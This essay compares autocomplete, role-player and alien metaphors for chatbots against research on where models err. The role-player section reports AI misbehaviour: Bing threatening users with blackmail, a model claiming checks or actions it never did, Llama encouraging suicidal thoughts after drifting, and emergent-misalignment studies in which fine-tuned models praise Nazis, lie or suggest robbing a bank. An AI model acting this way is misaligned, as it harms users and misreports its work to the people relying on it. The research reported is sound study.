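The arithmetic forecast failed almost at once. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 the same year, and its original version was a pure language model in this sense. According to Chiang, it almost always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly. Chiang made a similar mistake in 2023 by putting too much weight on GPT-3's 10% accuracy with five-digit numbers, which he took as a sign that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic. This was fair to GPT-3, but current chatbots routinely add five-digit numbers.

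Chatbots now handle the other examples too. They answer the bear question with ordinary safety advice and can discuss how to improve a catapult. Bender and Koller also doubted that a model trained only on Java code, without examples of what the programs do, could work out a program's output. Chatbots now work out the output of short programs.

Bender and Koller have a good answer to some of this. Their argument concerned systems trained on form alone, and they accepted that a model could learn some meaning from other data. They conceded that public Java code contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, though they thought a learner would need help to recognise them. Developers now train many models on images and reward them for programs that run correctly, which supplies the kind of connection between form and meaning that was missing. *To Dissect an Octopus* also treats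 the octopus scenarios as illustrations of the argument, not as tests that could settle it.

The argument about meaning may still hold, but users don't talk to a text-only system. A user who treated the argument's examples as a list of things to distrust would now be flagging simple sums and short programs, most of which are correct.

### Planning ahead and proving something new

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published evidence that a program which writes one token at a time can plan, contrary to another common inference. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended with the words "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity included possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit",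 the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

The model still produced one token at a time, but the experiment rules out the assumption that it chooses each token without preparing for later ones. A user who makes that assumption will expect a chatbot to go wrong in any text whose beginning depends on its end, and will waste time checking for such errors. Planning a rhyme is fairly simple, however, and the experiment doesn't show how far ahead models plan in an argument or a contract.

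The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain if models can only recombine what they have read. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859, and no proof existed for a model to copy. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

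A defender of the parrot metaphor can point out that Lean could reject bad steps and that Alpöge guided the approach, at least until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A system that produces many plausible attempts and discards the failures may get a long way, but only if some attempts are good enough to succeed, and sampling familiar phrases at random would never produce a proof of that length. The result therefore refutes the forecast that such systems cannot find anything new, but it provides little evidence about how often Claude is wrong when nothing checks its answers.

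### What the training leaves behind

Defenders of the autocomplete picture can give up all these negative forecasts and keep the positive ones. Pretraining shaped the model, and its effects can persist in a system that does much more than complete text. McCoy and colleagues compare this to human back pain, which biologists have traced partly to walking upright with a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. The cipher results for o1 are the best evidence for this reply, because the model had improved enormously but still showed the old pattern.

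Critics answer that "autocomplete" leaves out much of the training. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer even when it is unlikely as text. McCoy and colleagues designed their 2023 experiments around next-word prediction alone, but said at the time that a complete analysis would have to include later training. In their 2024 paper, they accept that o1's strength on rare tasks should be expected from a model optimised for reasoning.

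The critics also argue that predicting text well can require far more than repetition. Chiang explains why in the same essay that compares ChatGPT to a JPEG. The best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which could also solve sums that were not in the file.

The penalty used in pretraining creates the same incentive. Suppose a model has to predict the answer to 245 + 821. If it has learned only that sums of two three-digit numbers lie between 200 and 1,998, and spreads its probability evenly over those 1,799 answers, its penalty is the natural logarithm of 1,799, or about 7.5. A model that can add gives 1,066 a probability close to 1, so its penalty is close to 0. Nothing in the objective confines a model to parroting, but training doesn't guarantee that it will find the general method, and GPT-3 evidently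 hadn't found it for long numbers.

Chiang also proposed a test: his JPEG analogy would stop applying once models produced text good enough to train new models, which he suspected would take a major breakthrough. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on R1's output. The practice is now common, although developers usually select the text they use. By Chiang's own test, the analogy fits less well than it did.

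A user who takes the later training into account should check different answers. The pull towards common text should be weakest in mathematics and programming, where developers can reward correct answers automatically. It should be stronger where answers can't be checked automatically and the right one is uncommon, such as an unusual spelling in an old letter or the less famous of two people with the same name. The cipher studies don't test this prediction, and a user would need to know a fair amount about training to make it. Experiments have begun to test whether explaining the mechanism to ordinary users improves their judgement.

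## The role-player: a simulator of characters

Much of the text in pretraining records people talking, arguing and telling stories. To continue a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum, a model has to infer what kind of person is speaking and what that person would say next. The role-player metaphor treats the helpful chatbot as one of many characters the model can play.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), later published in Nature, took much of this view from "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus on the forum LessWrong. The paper distinguishes the simulator, which is the model producing text token by token, from the characters that appear in the text. A character can have beliefs and aims, at least in the way that people in a novel do. On this view the simulator has none, and it produces a liar as readily as an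 honest person if the text calls for one.

A chatbot usually plays a helpful assistant because the text it continues begins with the developer's hidden description of one. The conversation becomes part of that text and can add to the description or override it. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain the behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 reportedly threatened users with blackmail and claimed to be in love. Rejected lovers and rogue computers are familiar characters in fiction, and users had, deliberately or not, steered the conversation toward them.

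That paper was about models straight from pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, applies the idea to the chatbots people use. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, a user would predict a chatbot's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

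### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is more like an improviser, who starts with a range of possible characters and narrows it with every line, than an actor, who usually studies a part in advance. They explain the difference with the game of twenty questions.

Suppose a player asks a friend to think of an object, then learns by asking questions that it is not alive, is smaller than a car and belongs in a kitchen. The friend chose a kettle at the start, so every answer described the kettle, and the friend will name it however often the player asks what the object was. A chatbot given the same instruction need not have chosen anything. It can give plausible answers that rule out living things, then large objects, then objects that don't belong in a kitchen. When the player asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits those answers, perhaps a kettle.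 If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a toaster, which also fits.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a chatbot can't keep a secret if its replies depend only on the visible conversation. Suppose a player is trying to guess the chatbot's secret object, a kettle and a toaster both still fit, and the player asks whether the object holds water. The chatbot's probability of answering yes should be 100% if the secret is a kettle and 0% if it is a toaster. But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the probability must be the same too. The chatbot's answers may still never contradict each other, even though it isn't keeping a secret.

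Looking for contradictions is therefore a weak test of whether a chatbot playing twenty questions has chosen a word. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a chatbot benchmark, includes a version of the game that the model loses as soon as its answers conflict, but a model that never chose a word could still win by keeping its answers consistent.

Baldelli and colleagues devised a stricter test with Hangman, in which the host picks a secret word and the player guesses letters. They had models host the game and copied each conversation after four turns. In one copy, they asked for the secret word. In the others, they asked one at a time about five words that fitted the game so far, including the word the model had revealed in the first copy. A model passed if it said yes only to that word and had not given it away earlier.

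Four open-weight models from 2025 each played 50 games. They passed in 2% to 12% of games when the software discarded their hidden reasoning after every turn, as standard chat products did, and in 82% to 98% when it kept the reasoning, which let them read their earlier choices. Shanahan and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that a hidden note would fix the problem. Baldelli and colleagues also recorded the failure in the ordinary chat versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

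There is less evidence on twenty questions itself. *Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) describes a classroom version played with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. After learning that the object was man-made, the player asked whether it was relatively small, and re-ran that question 16 times. The model answered yes 14 times and no twice. The game that followed a yes ended at a lamp, and the one that followed a no ended at a car. This is a single case, and it re-ran an answer from the middle of the game, not the final reveal. Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026.

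The role-player metaphor gave an excellent forecast for a user who needs a chatbot to keep a secret. Without its earlier reasoning, Qwen3 235B, the largest model in the Hangman test, failed 44 games and passed six, a ratio of failures to passes of 7.3. With that reasoning, it failed one and passed 49, a ratio of 0.02. The user therefore also needs to know what the product stores between turns, which the metaphor doesn't help with.

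Hangman makes up very little of chatbot use, but the same failure can spoil more serious work. A medical student might practise diagnosis on a chatbot that plays the patient. In Baldelli and colleagues' version of this exercise, the models stuck to one illness in only 2% to 26% of conversations, and in 16% to 82% when the software saved their reasoning. The student would probably not notice, because each answer fits the ones before it.

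### Mistakes that suit the part

The quality of a model's work should depend on whose work the text appears to be, just as a good novelist can write a bad student's essay. Marks and colleagues note that pretrained models can write high-quality code but often don't, because it is not always the most probable continuation. This suggests asking for an expert's answer, and being wary of what a model adds to careless work. But post-training teaches models to write good code by default, so the effect should be weaker in current chatbots. Marks and colleagues don't measure how much of it remains.

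The role can also make a false statement likely. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that was trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and names France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions. The model is playing a knowledgeable person from before the 2022 final, who would have given the same answer.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest generating a reply several times to find out what kind of falsehood it contains. Made-up details should vary, while a false belief that the character holds sincerely, like the one about France, should stay the same. A deceptive character might also repeat itself, but it should tell different stories to people who know different things, as a crooked car dealer lies about the mileage only to buyers who haven't seen it. Asking twice, the check drawn from the orange juice comparison, would therefore catch inventions but miss sincere mistakes.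 They argue this from reasoning and report no experiment testing it.

The metaphor is probably most useful for judging what a chatbot says about itself. Most of the characters in the training text are human, so the assistant character can pick up human details. Marks and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business promised one customer a personal delivery and described its outfit as a navy blazer and a red tie.

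A chatbot playing an assistant might claim to have double-checked the figures because a person doing the same job could say so truthfully. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as an actor therefore has reason to doubt any report of work that leaves no trace. Someone who thinks of it as an intern has more reason to believe the report, because a colleague who reports a check has usually made one. Giving way when a user objects also fits the role of an agreeable assistant.

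### Drifting out of character

If the conversation helps to select the character, a chatbot should sometimes slip out of its usual one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this inside three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and recorded its internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then calculated a direction in that activity:

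Assistant Axis = average activity as the default assistant − average activity in the other roles

A reply's position along this axis measures how assistant-like the model's activity is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes using the same kind of subtraction to produce "persona vectors" for single traits. According to Marks and colleagues, researchers have found such vectors for flattery and for inventing facts, and can strengthen either behaviour by adding its vector to a model's activity. Some invented facts may therefore have as much to do with the character as with gaps in the model's knowledge.

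To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in four kinds of conversation, with 100 of each kind, lasting up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant when the subject was coding or writing. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

The content of the conversation seems to have mattered more than its length. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. So users have more reason to be careful when a conversation turns emotional, or turns to the chatbot's inner life, than after a dozen requests about a spreadsheet. These results come from conversations of 15 turns and don't show what happens after several hundred.

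In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. When the researchers limited how far the activity of two of the models could move from the assistant, harmful replies to prompts that assigned a bad character fell by nearly 60%, and the models did no worse on tests of ability. This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour. But the study counted harmful and bizarre replies, so it doesn't establish that models also get more facts wrong after drifting.

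### One habit, a whole character

Some surprising evidence for the metaphor comes from models that learned one bad habit. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

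Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of character would write such code. In the simplest version of their account, training works like Bayes' rule applied to characters:

P(character | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | character) × P(character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest assistant is at first 99 times as probable as a malicious one, but that the malicious one is 1,000 times as likely to supply insecure code unasked. After one example of such code, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the assistant is malicious, and a malicious character gives bad advice on other subjects too. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't quite support treating training as nothing more than this kind of updating. The idea also applies to harmless habits. A model trained to use outdated names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the 19th century.

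Researchers have also found signs of the characters inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity, the "toxic persona", that is strongest when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Further training on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misbehaviour.

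*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single pattern produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

"A whole character" nevertheless overstates what happened. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open-weight models it appeared consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. The effect also appeared late in training, and stopping early prevented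 it. Models stopped early kept, on average, 93% of what they had learned about the task, so a model can learn most of a bad habit without taking on the character expected to come with it.

Developers also rarely train a model on bad examples alone. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a critique that narrow training is an unrealistic substitute for the full training process. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples about one subject and a larger number of harmless ones about others. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but did so up to 8.7% of the time when a question touched on the subject of the harmful examples. They suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in response to certain cues. If so, good answers on several subjects give a user less reason to trust the same character on a new one.

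### What the character leaves out

An author who thinks that water boils at 50°C may write a brilliant chemist who believes the same. Marks and colleagues use this comparison to explain why models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the r's in "strawberry". The character is supposed to get these right, but the model lacks the ability to portray it correctly. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help predict the errors, because nothing about a helpful and knowledgeable assistant suggests that it will miscount letters, make arithmetic mistakes or misread a chart.

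The same defence makes the view hard to refute. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, its written reasoning contained the correct conclusion, but its answer began with a denial, followed by an apology and a correction. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model had conflicting ideas of the character, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. They may be right, but the view could have explained a confident wrong answer equally well, as the behaviour of a different character. They acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour supports their view.

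Their better reply is that the view predicts the effects of training. If insecure code changes the character because it suggests malice, the same code should do much less damage when the user in the training examples has asked for it, and experiments have found that it does. But Dubiński and colleagues showed that some prompts could still bring out misbehaviour after such training, including innocent prompts that resembled the training instructions in form, even when they meant the opposite. We would expect a character to respond to the meaning of a request, so this result fits autocomplete better. Even when such predictions succeed, they are more useful to developers than to users, who seldom know what examples a model learned from.

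It is also unclear how long the metaphor will apply. Shanahan and colleagues said in 2023 that they did not know how well it would survive reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character, but they studied fairly small models. Marks and colleagues describe a sign of a tighter connection in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it text in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a task Claude prefers and one it tries to avoid, and had it continue the user's words. In one example, the coin landed in favour of the preferred task 88% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The pretrained model, before post-training, typically gave the two results about equal probability, as a neutral simulator should. After post-training, the assistant's preferences influenced what the model wrote for the user.

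Marks and colleagues reply that a character's traits could leak into the rest of the text without the model ceasing to be a simulator. They add that post-training grew substantially during 2025 without making their view noticeably worse at predicting chatbots, though they think this could change. This is an impression from people who work with the models, not a measurement, and it should be weighed against Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models less like people. If post-training does eventually leave one stable character, users will no longer need to ask which character is speaking. They will again be predicting a single helpful assistant, much as they do with the intern metaphor, and will miss the same errors.

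## The alien mind: failures that do not follow human difficulty

Unlike users who picture an intern or a helpful assistant, those who call chatbots alien don't expect tasks that are easy for people to be easy for a chatbot. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" who could talk to us in an eerily human way. He asked what kind of intelligence this was, if it was intelligence but not the human kind. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opens *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024) with his remark.

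The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of analogies for AI, lists the alien metaphor with a monstrous version of it, the "shoggoth", a shapeless creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In a cartoon popular among AI researchers, the shoggoth wears a small smiley-face mask, which stands for the friendly manner that post-training adds. The cartoon combines the alien with the role-player by showing an unfamiliar creature playing a familiar character.

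Murray Shanahan, who helped develop the role-play view, wrote about strange minds several years before ChatGPT. His 2016 essay *Conscious Exotica* places possible minds on a chart, with one axis for how human-like a being's behaviour is and another for its capacity for consciousness. Exotica are beings that may be conscious but are very unlike us. He returned to the term in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), where he asks whether it could make sense to call the characters that chatbots play conscious. Answering that question wouldn't help a user decide which replies to check.

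Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, prefers to call language models ghosts, meaning imperfect replicas of humanity. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) he contrasted them with animals, because evolution shaped animal minds while developers distil language models from documents that people wrote. In a review of 2025 he added that models' abilities rise sharply around tasks whose answers a computer can check during training, and are uneven elsewhere. This predicts where models will do well, but the prediction comes from facts about post-training, and someone who thinks of the model as autocomplete with extra training would make the same one.

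These writers, and Mollick in his "alien person" phase, claim that human difficulty, usually measured as the share of people who get a task wrong, is a poor guide to where a model will fail. It is still some guide, since Lampinen and colleagues found that the syllogisms people got wrong more often were also harder for the models of 2022 and 2023.

More recent evidence is mixed. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares models' failures with the error rates of a nationwide group of exam candidates. Giving models more computation for reasoning changed both how many questions they got right and which ones. How closely their failures followed human difficulty varied between model families. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI grading of short answers, found that models were not reliably worse at marking the questions on which human markers disagreed. The estimated relationship was close to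 zero but very uncertain, and disagreement between markers is only a rough measure of difficulty. How well human difficulty predicts a chatbot's errors may therefore depend on the model.

### Mitchell's objection

Mitchell agrees that chatbots fail in ways that people don't. An episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* introduces her as arguing that AI is a form of "alien intelligence". In her later Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, she writes that a person who has one skill often has similar ones, but that this does not hold for AI.

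In one of her examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks of this kind to school mathematics problems and found that all the models they tested did substantially worse. Someone who had watched a model solve the original problems would have had little reason to expect that. But a hurried pupil might also subtract the five, so an error can surprise users without being especially alien.

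Mitchell objects to picturing AI as an individual mind of any sort. She argues that this picture makes it seem natural to give a language model an IQ test or a bar exam, although those tests assume that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. She says it also encourages people to treat chatbots as companions or therapists. She describes other scholars' alternative, which is to class language models with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies as technologies that give people access to what others have learned.

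This criticism also applies to the alien metaphor, because an alien is still an individual mind. A user who pictures one may stop expecting human strengths but still expect the consistency of a single being, which either can count or can't. The library metaphor gives users a good reason not to confide in a chatbot, and it may be a better starting point for copyright law, but it doesn't help them predict that an irrelevant detail about kiwis will make a chatbot get a sum wrong.

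Mitchell's most useful suggestion for predicting errors comes from psychologists who study babies and animals, which they sometimes call alien intelligences. These researchers can't ask their subjects what they understand, so they vary a task in controlled ways and see which changes affect the subjects' behavior. A chatbot user can do the same on a small scale by rewording a question or adding a detail that shouldn't change the answer.

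### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, including Mollick, reports the best-known experiment on uneven abilities. The researchers gave work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. The "frontier" separates what AI can do from what it can't, and it is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides.

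On 18 tasks inside the frontier, which involved inventing and marketing a new product, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average than those without it, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work rated more than 40% higher in quality. In another task, which the researchers chose to lie outside the frontier, the consultants had to advise a company's chief executive using a spreadsheet and notes from staff interviews. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the notes contained details that changed the conclusion. About 84% of the consultants without AI got this right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it, an average drop of 19 percentage points.

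The result is good evidence that skilled professionals could not tell when GPT-4 was misleading them, but weaker evidence that the model was alien. Overlooking something in the interview notes because the spreadsheet looks complete is a typical human mistake, and about one in six of the unaided consultants also reached the wrong answer. The researchers picked a single task because they expected GPT-4 to fail on it, so the experiment can't show how often consultants face such tasks. GPT-4 is also long out of date.

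### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the problem more directly by asking people what they expect. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, they collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, which covered school, university and professional subjects, along with reasoning puzzles designed to be hard for language models.

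Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw whether the model had got a different question right, and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, they didn't treat success on a question about a television comedy as evidence about the model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on.

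When people did revise their estimates, they did so in ways that would make sense if they were judging a person. They were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than a right one (46% versus 32%, as estimated with BERT). A wrong answer to an easy question tended to lower their confidence on a hard one, while a right answer did little to raise it. This is close to what the economists Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for the model.

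Such inferences were sometimes badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, correctly calculated an economic quantity but got a sum with small whole numbers wrong. It correctly tracked which footballers had swapped positions in one question but failed to in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second question right.

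To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's actual answers:

score for one question = yb + a(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and a is the weight on errors. Suppose b is 0.8. If the model is right, the second term disappears and the score is 0.8. If it is wrong, the first term disappears and the score is 0.2a, out of a maximum of a. With a = 1, that is 0.2 out of 1. With a = 99, it is 19.8 out of 99, so this one misplaced belief loses 79.2 points, while a well-placed belief can add at most 1. The researchers averaged the scores over many questions and divided by the highest possible average, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

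The weight also corresponds to a rule for using the model. A person who minds errors a times as much as missed opportunities should rely on an answer only when b is at least a/(1 + a). That threshold is 50% when a = 1 and 99% when a = 99. These are the scores for four of the eight models:

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
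| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% threshold but the worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) quotes Rambachan saying that better models "can almost trick people" into expecting success on related questions.

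The reversal in the table is tiny. GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%, and at 99% all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. With a = 99, nearly all the points come from questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly the average disbelief in those answers. GPT-4's score therefore means that people would have given its wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca's. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a difference this small may be partly chance. Most of the beliefs were also estimated with BERT, which had learned from the survey but often mispredicted whether someone would change their mind.

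More importantly, the figure was above 60% for every model. People were fairly confident in wrong answers, and using a stronger model did not help.

The survey alone can't show that models are harder to predict than people, because people misjudge each other too. A small side study tested this with school chemistry questions and simple logic puzzles. Participants knew that each answer came from a human or an AI system, but not which. When they were confident an answer would be right, it was right more often if a human had given it. Their confidence also predicted humans' accuracy better than models'. This is the best direct evidence in the study for the alien view, but the side study covered only two narrow subjects, and the human answers came from only 15 people.

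These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and people have had years of practice with chatbots since. Rambachan and his colleagues thought such experience might improve people's forecasts.

### Easy questions in late 2026

Newer models still fail on easy questions, though rarely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model has to look at a picture of several coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

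The researchers at Google arranged the questions in 136 families of four close variants to test whether a model could get easy questions right every time. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to get every variant in a family right across repeated attempts, they passed 85.8% of families on average. The top score was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That model still made at least one error in about one family in 13. Yet each of the five could solve every family when it needed to succeed only once in several attempts.

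These models usually count the mugs correctly and occasionally don't, which is more like a lapse of attention in someone who knows how to count. The alien metaphor doesn't quite fit this pattern, because a being that lacked the human ability to count mugs should fail every time. It is still strange that a system that does research mathematics can have such lapses.

These questions also exaggerate how often models get easy questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues began with failures shared on social media. In May and June 2026 they wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong in at least one of four attempts. They also required "shock value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd beside the model's other abilities. Users' own easy questions are not selected this way, so the best models should score higher on them than 96% to 98%.

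Mistakes of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. An earlier article by Rojas, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026), reports that misjudging a position, direction or path in an image made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects made up 23%.

"Check anything that depends on looking at a picture" is therefore a better rule than "expect the unexpected", but only slightly better on this exam. If a model answered 97% of the questions correctly and 73% of its errors were on the 316 questions with an image, it would get about 12 of those wrong, and about four of the 228 text questions. A user who flagged every image question would have a coverage of 0.73 but an error ratio of only 0.04, compared with 0.03 for the whole exam. The model would get image questions wrong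 about twice as often as text questions, but nearly all the flagged answers would still be right.

### Is the gap closing or moving?

Every version of the ARC-AGI puzzles is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the third version, which puts a model in something like a simple video game with no instructions. The model has to discover the goal and the rules by acting, and its score depends on how efficiently it does so compared with people. Human testers could solve every game, but the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026.

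By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A user who decided in March that AI can't learn an unfamiliar game would have been badly wrong by then. Changing the setup also raised Astra's score by about 30 points, so some of what looks like an alien weakness may come from the setup rather than the model.

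Scores on the earlier versions also started low and then rose. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that scores on the first version stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024, and that each new version was made in response to progress on the one before. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. Astra scored 95.8% on it in November 2026.

So the gap closes on each test, and researchers then find it on another. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported results on 85 visual questions that take more than a single glance to answer, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. None of the six got any of the five tangled-loop questions right. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a November test with 2,876 items, eight models had three tries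 at each item. All eight failed all three tries on 16% of the items, and on 62% of the items that involved counting. These figures predate the addition of a newer OpenAI model.

Test designers will keep finding such gaps as long as they exist, because they search for them and discard questions that models can already answer. A low score on a new test therefore proves that a gap remains but is little guide to its size. A better measure would be the share of ordinary requests, easy for a person, that a chatbot gets wrong. None of these tests estimates that share, though *Humanity's First Exam* comes closest. On a single try, the best models of November had little trouble with questions that had tripped models by June, which suggests that for everyday questions the gap is shrinking as well as moving. The remaining gap seems to be mostly in vision.

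### What an alien would get wrong

A user who thinks of a chatbot as an alien will know that it may fail at tasks people find easy, but not which ones. Treating all such tasks as likely failures would be worse than useless with current models, since they get almost all of them right.

Defenders of the alien metaphor can answer that no forecast is better than a false one. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) argues that we don't understand AI well enough to make confident predictions from any analogy, and "alien" comes closest to conveying this. The essay *Against LLM reductionism* calls what happens inside models "more alien" than human thought, and recommends caution about both what they can and can't do. On this view, trusting a chatbot less and testing it more is the right response to the metaphor.

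The score that Vafa and colleagues devised can measure the value of this lower trust. For example, three users might consult a model that is right 97% of the time. The first has 80% confidence in every answer. The second has heard that the model is alien and has 50% confidence in every answer. The third can pick out the errors, and has 80% confidence in right answers and 20% in wrong ones.

| User's belief | Score when errors count equally (a = 1) | Score when errors count 99 times as much |
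|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 50% for every answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% if right, 20% if wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Lower confidence helps when a mistake would be very harmful, as with a question about a drug dose. With a list of film recommendations, it mostly leads the user to ignore good answers. The third user does best in both cases, but needs information about the errors that the "alien" metaphor doesn't provide.

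Testing can provide some of it, and is the stronger half of the defenders' reply. A user who needs a chatbot to read meters from photographs can try it on photographs whose readings are known. If it fails on a third of them, a few trials will reveal the problem. Rare errors are much harder to find. If the model fails 3% of the time, and each failure is independent of the others, ten trials will turn up no errors 74% of the time, and a hundred trials will turn up none about 5% of the time.

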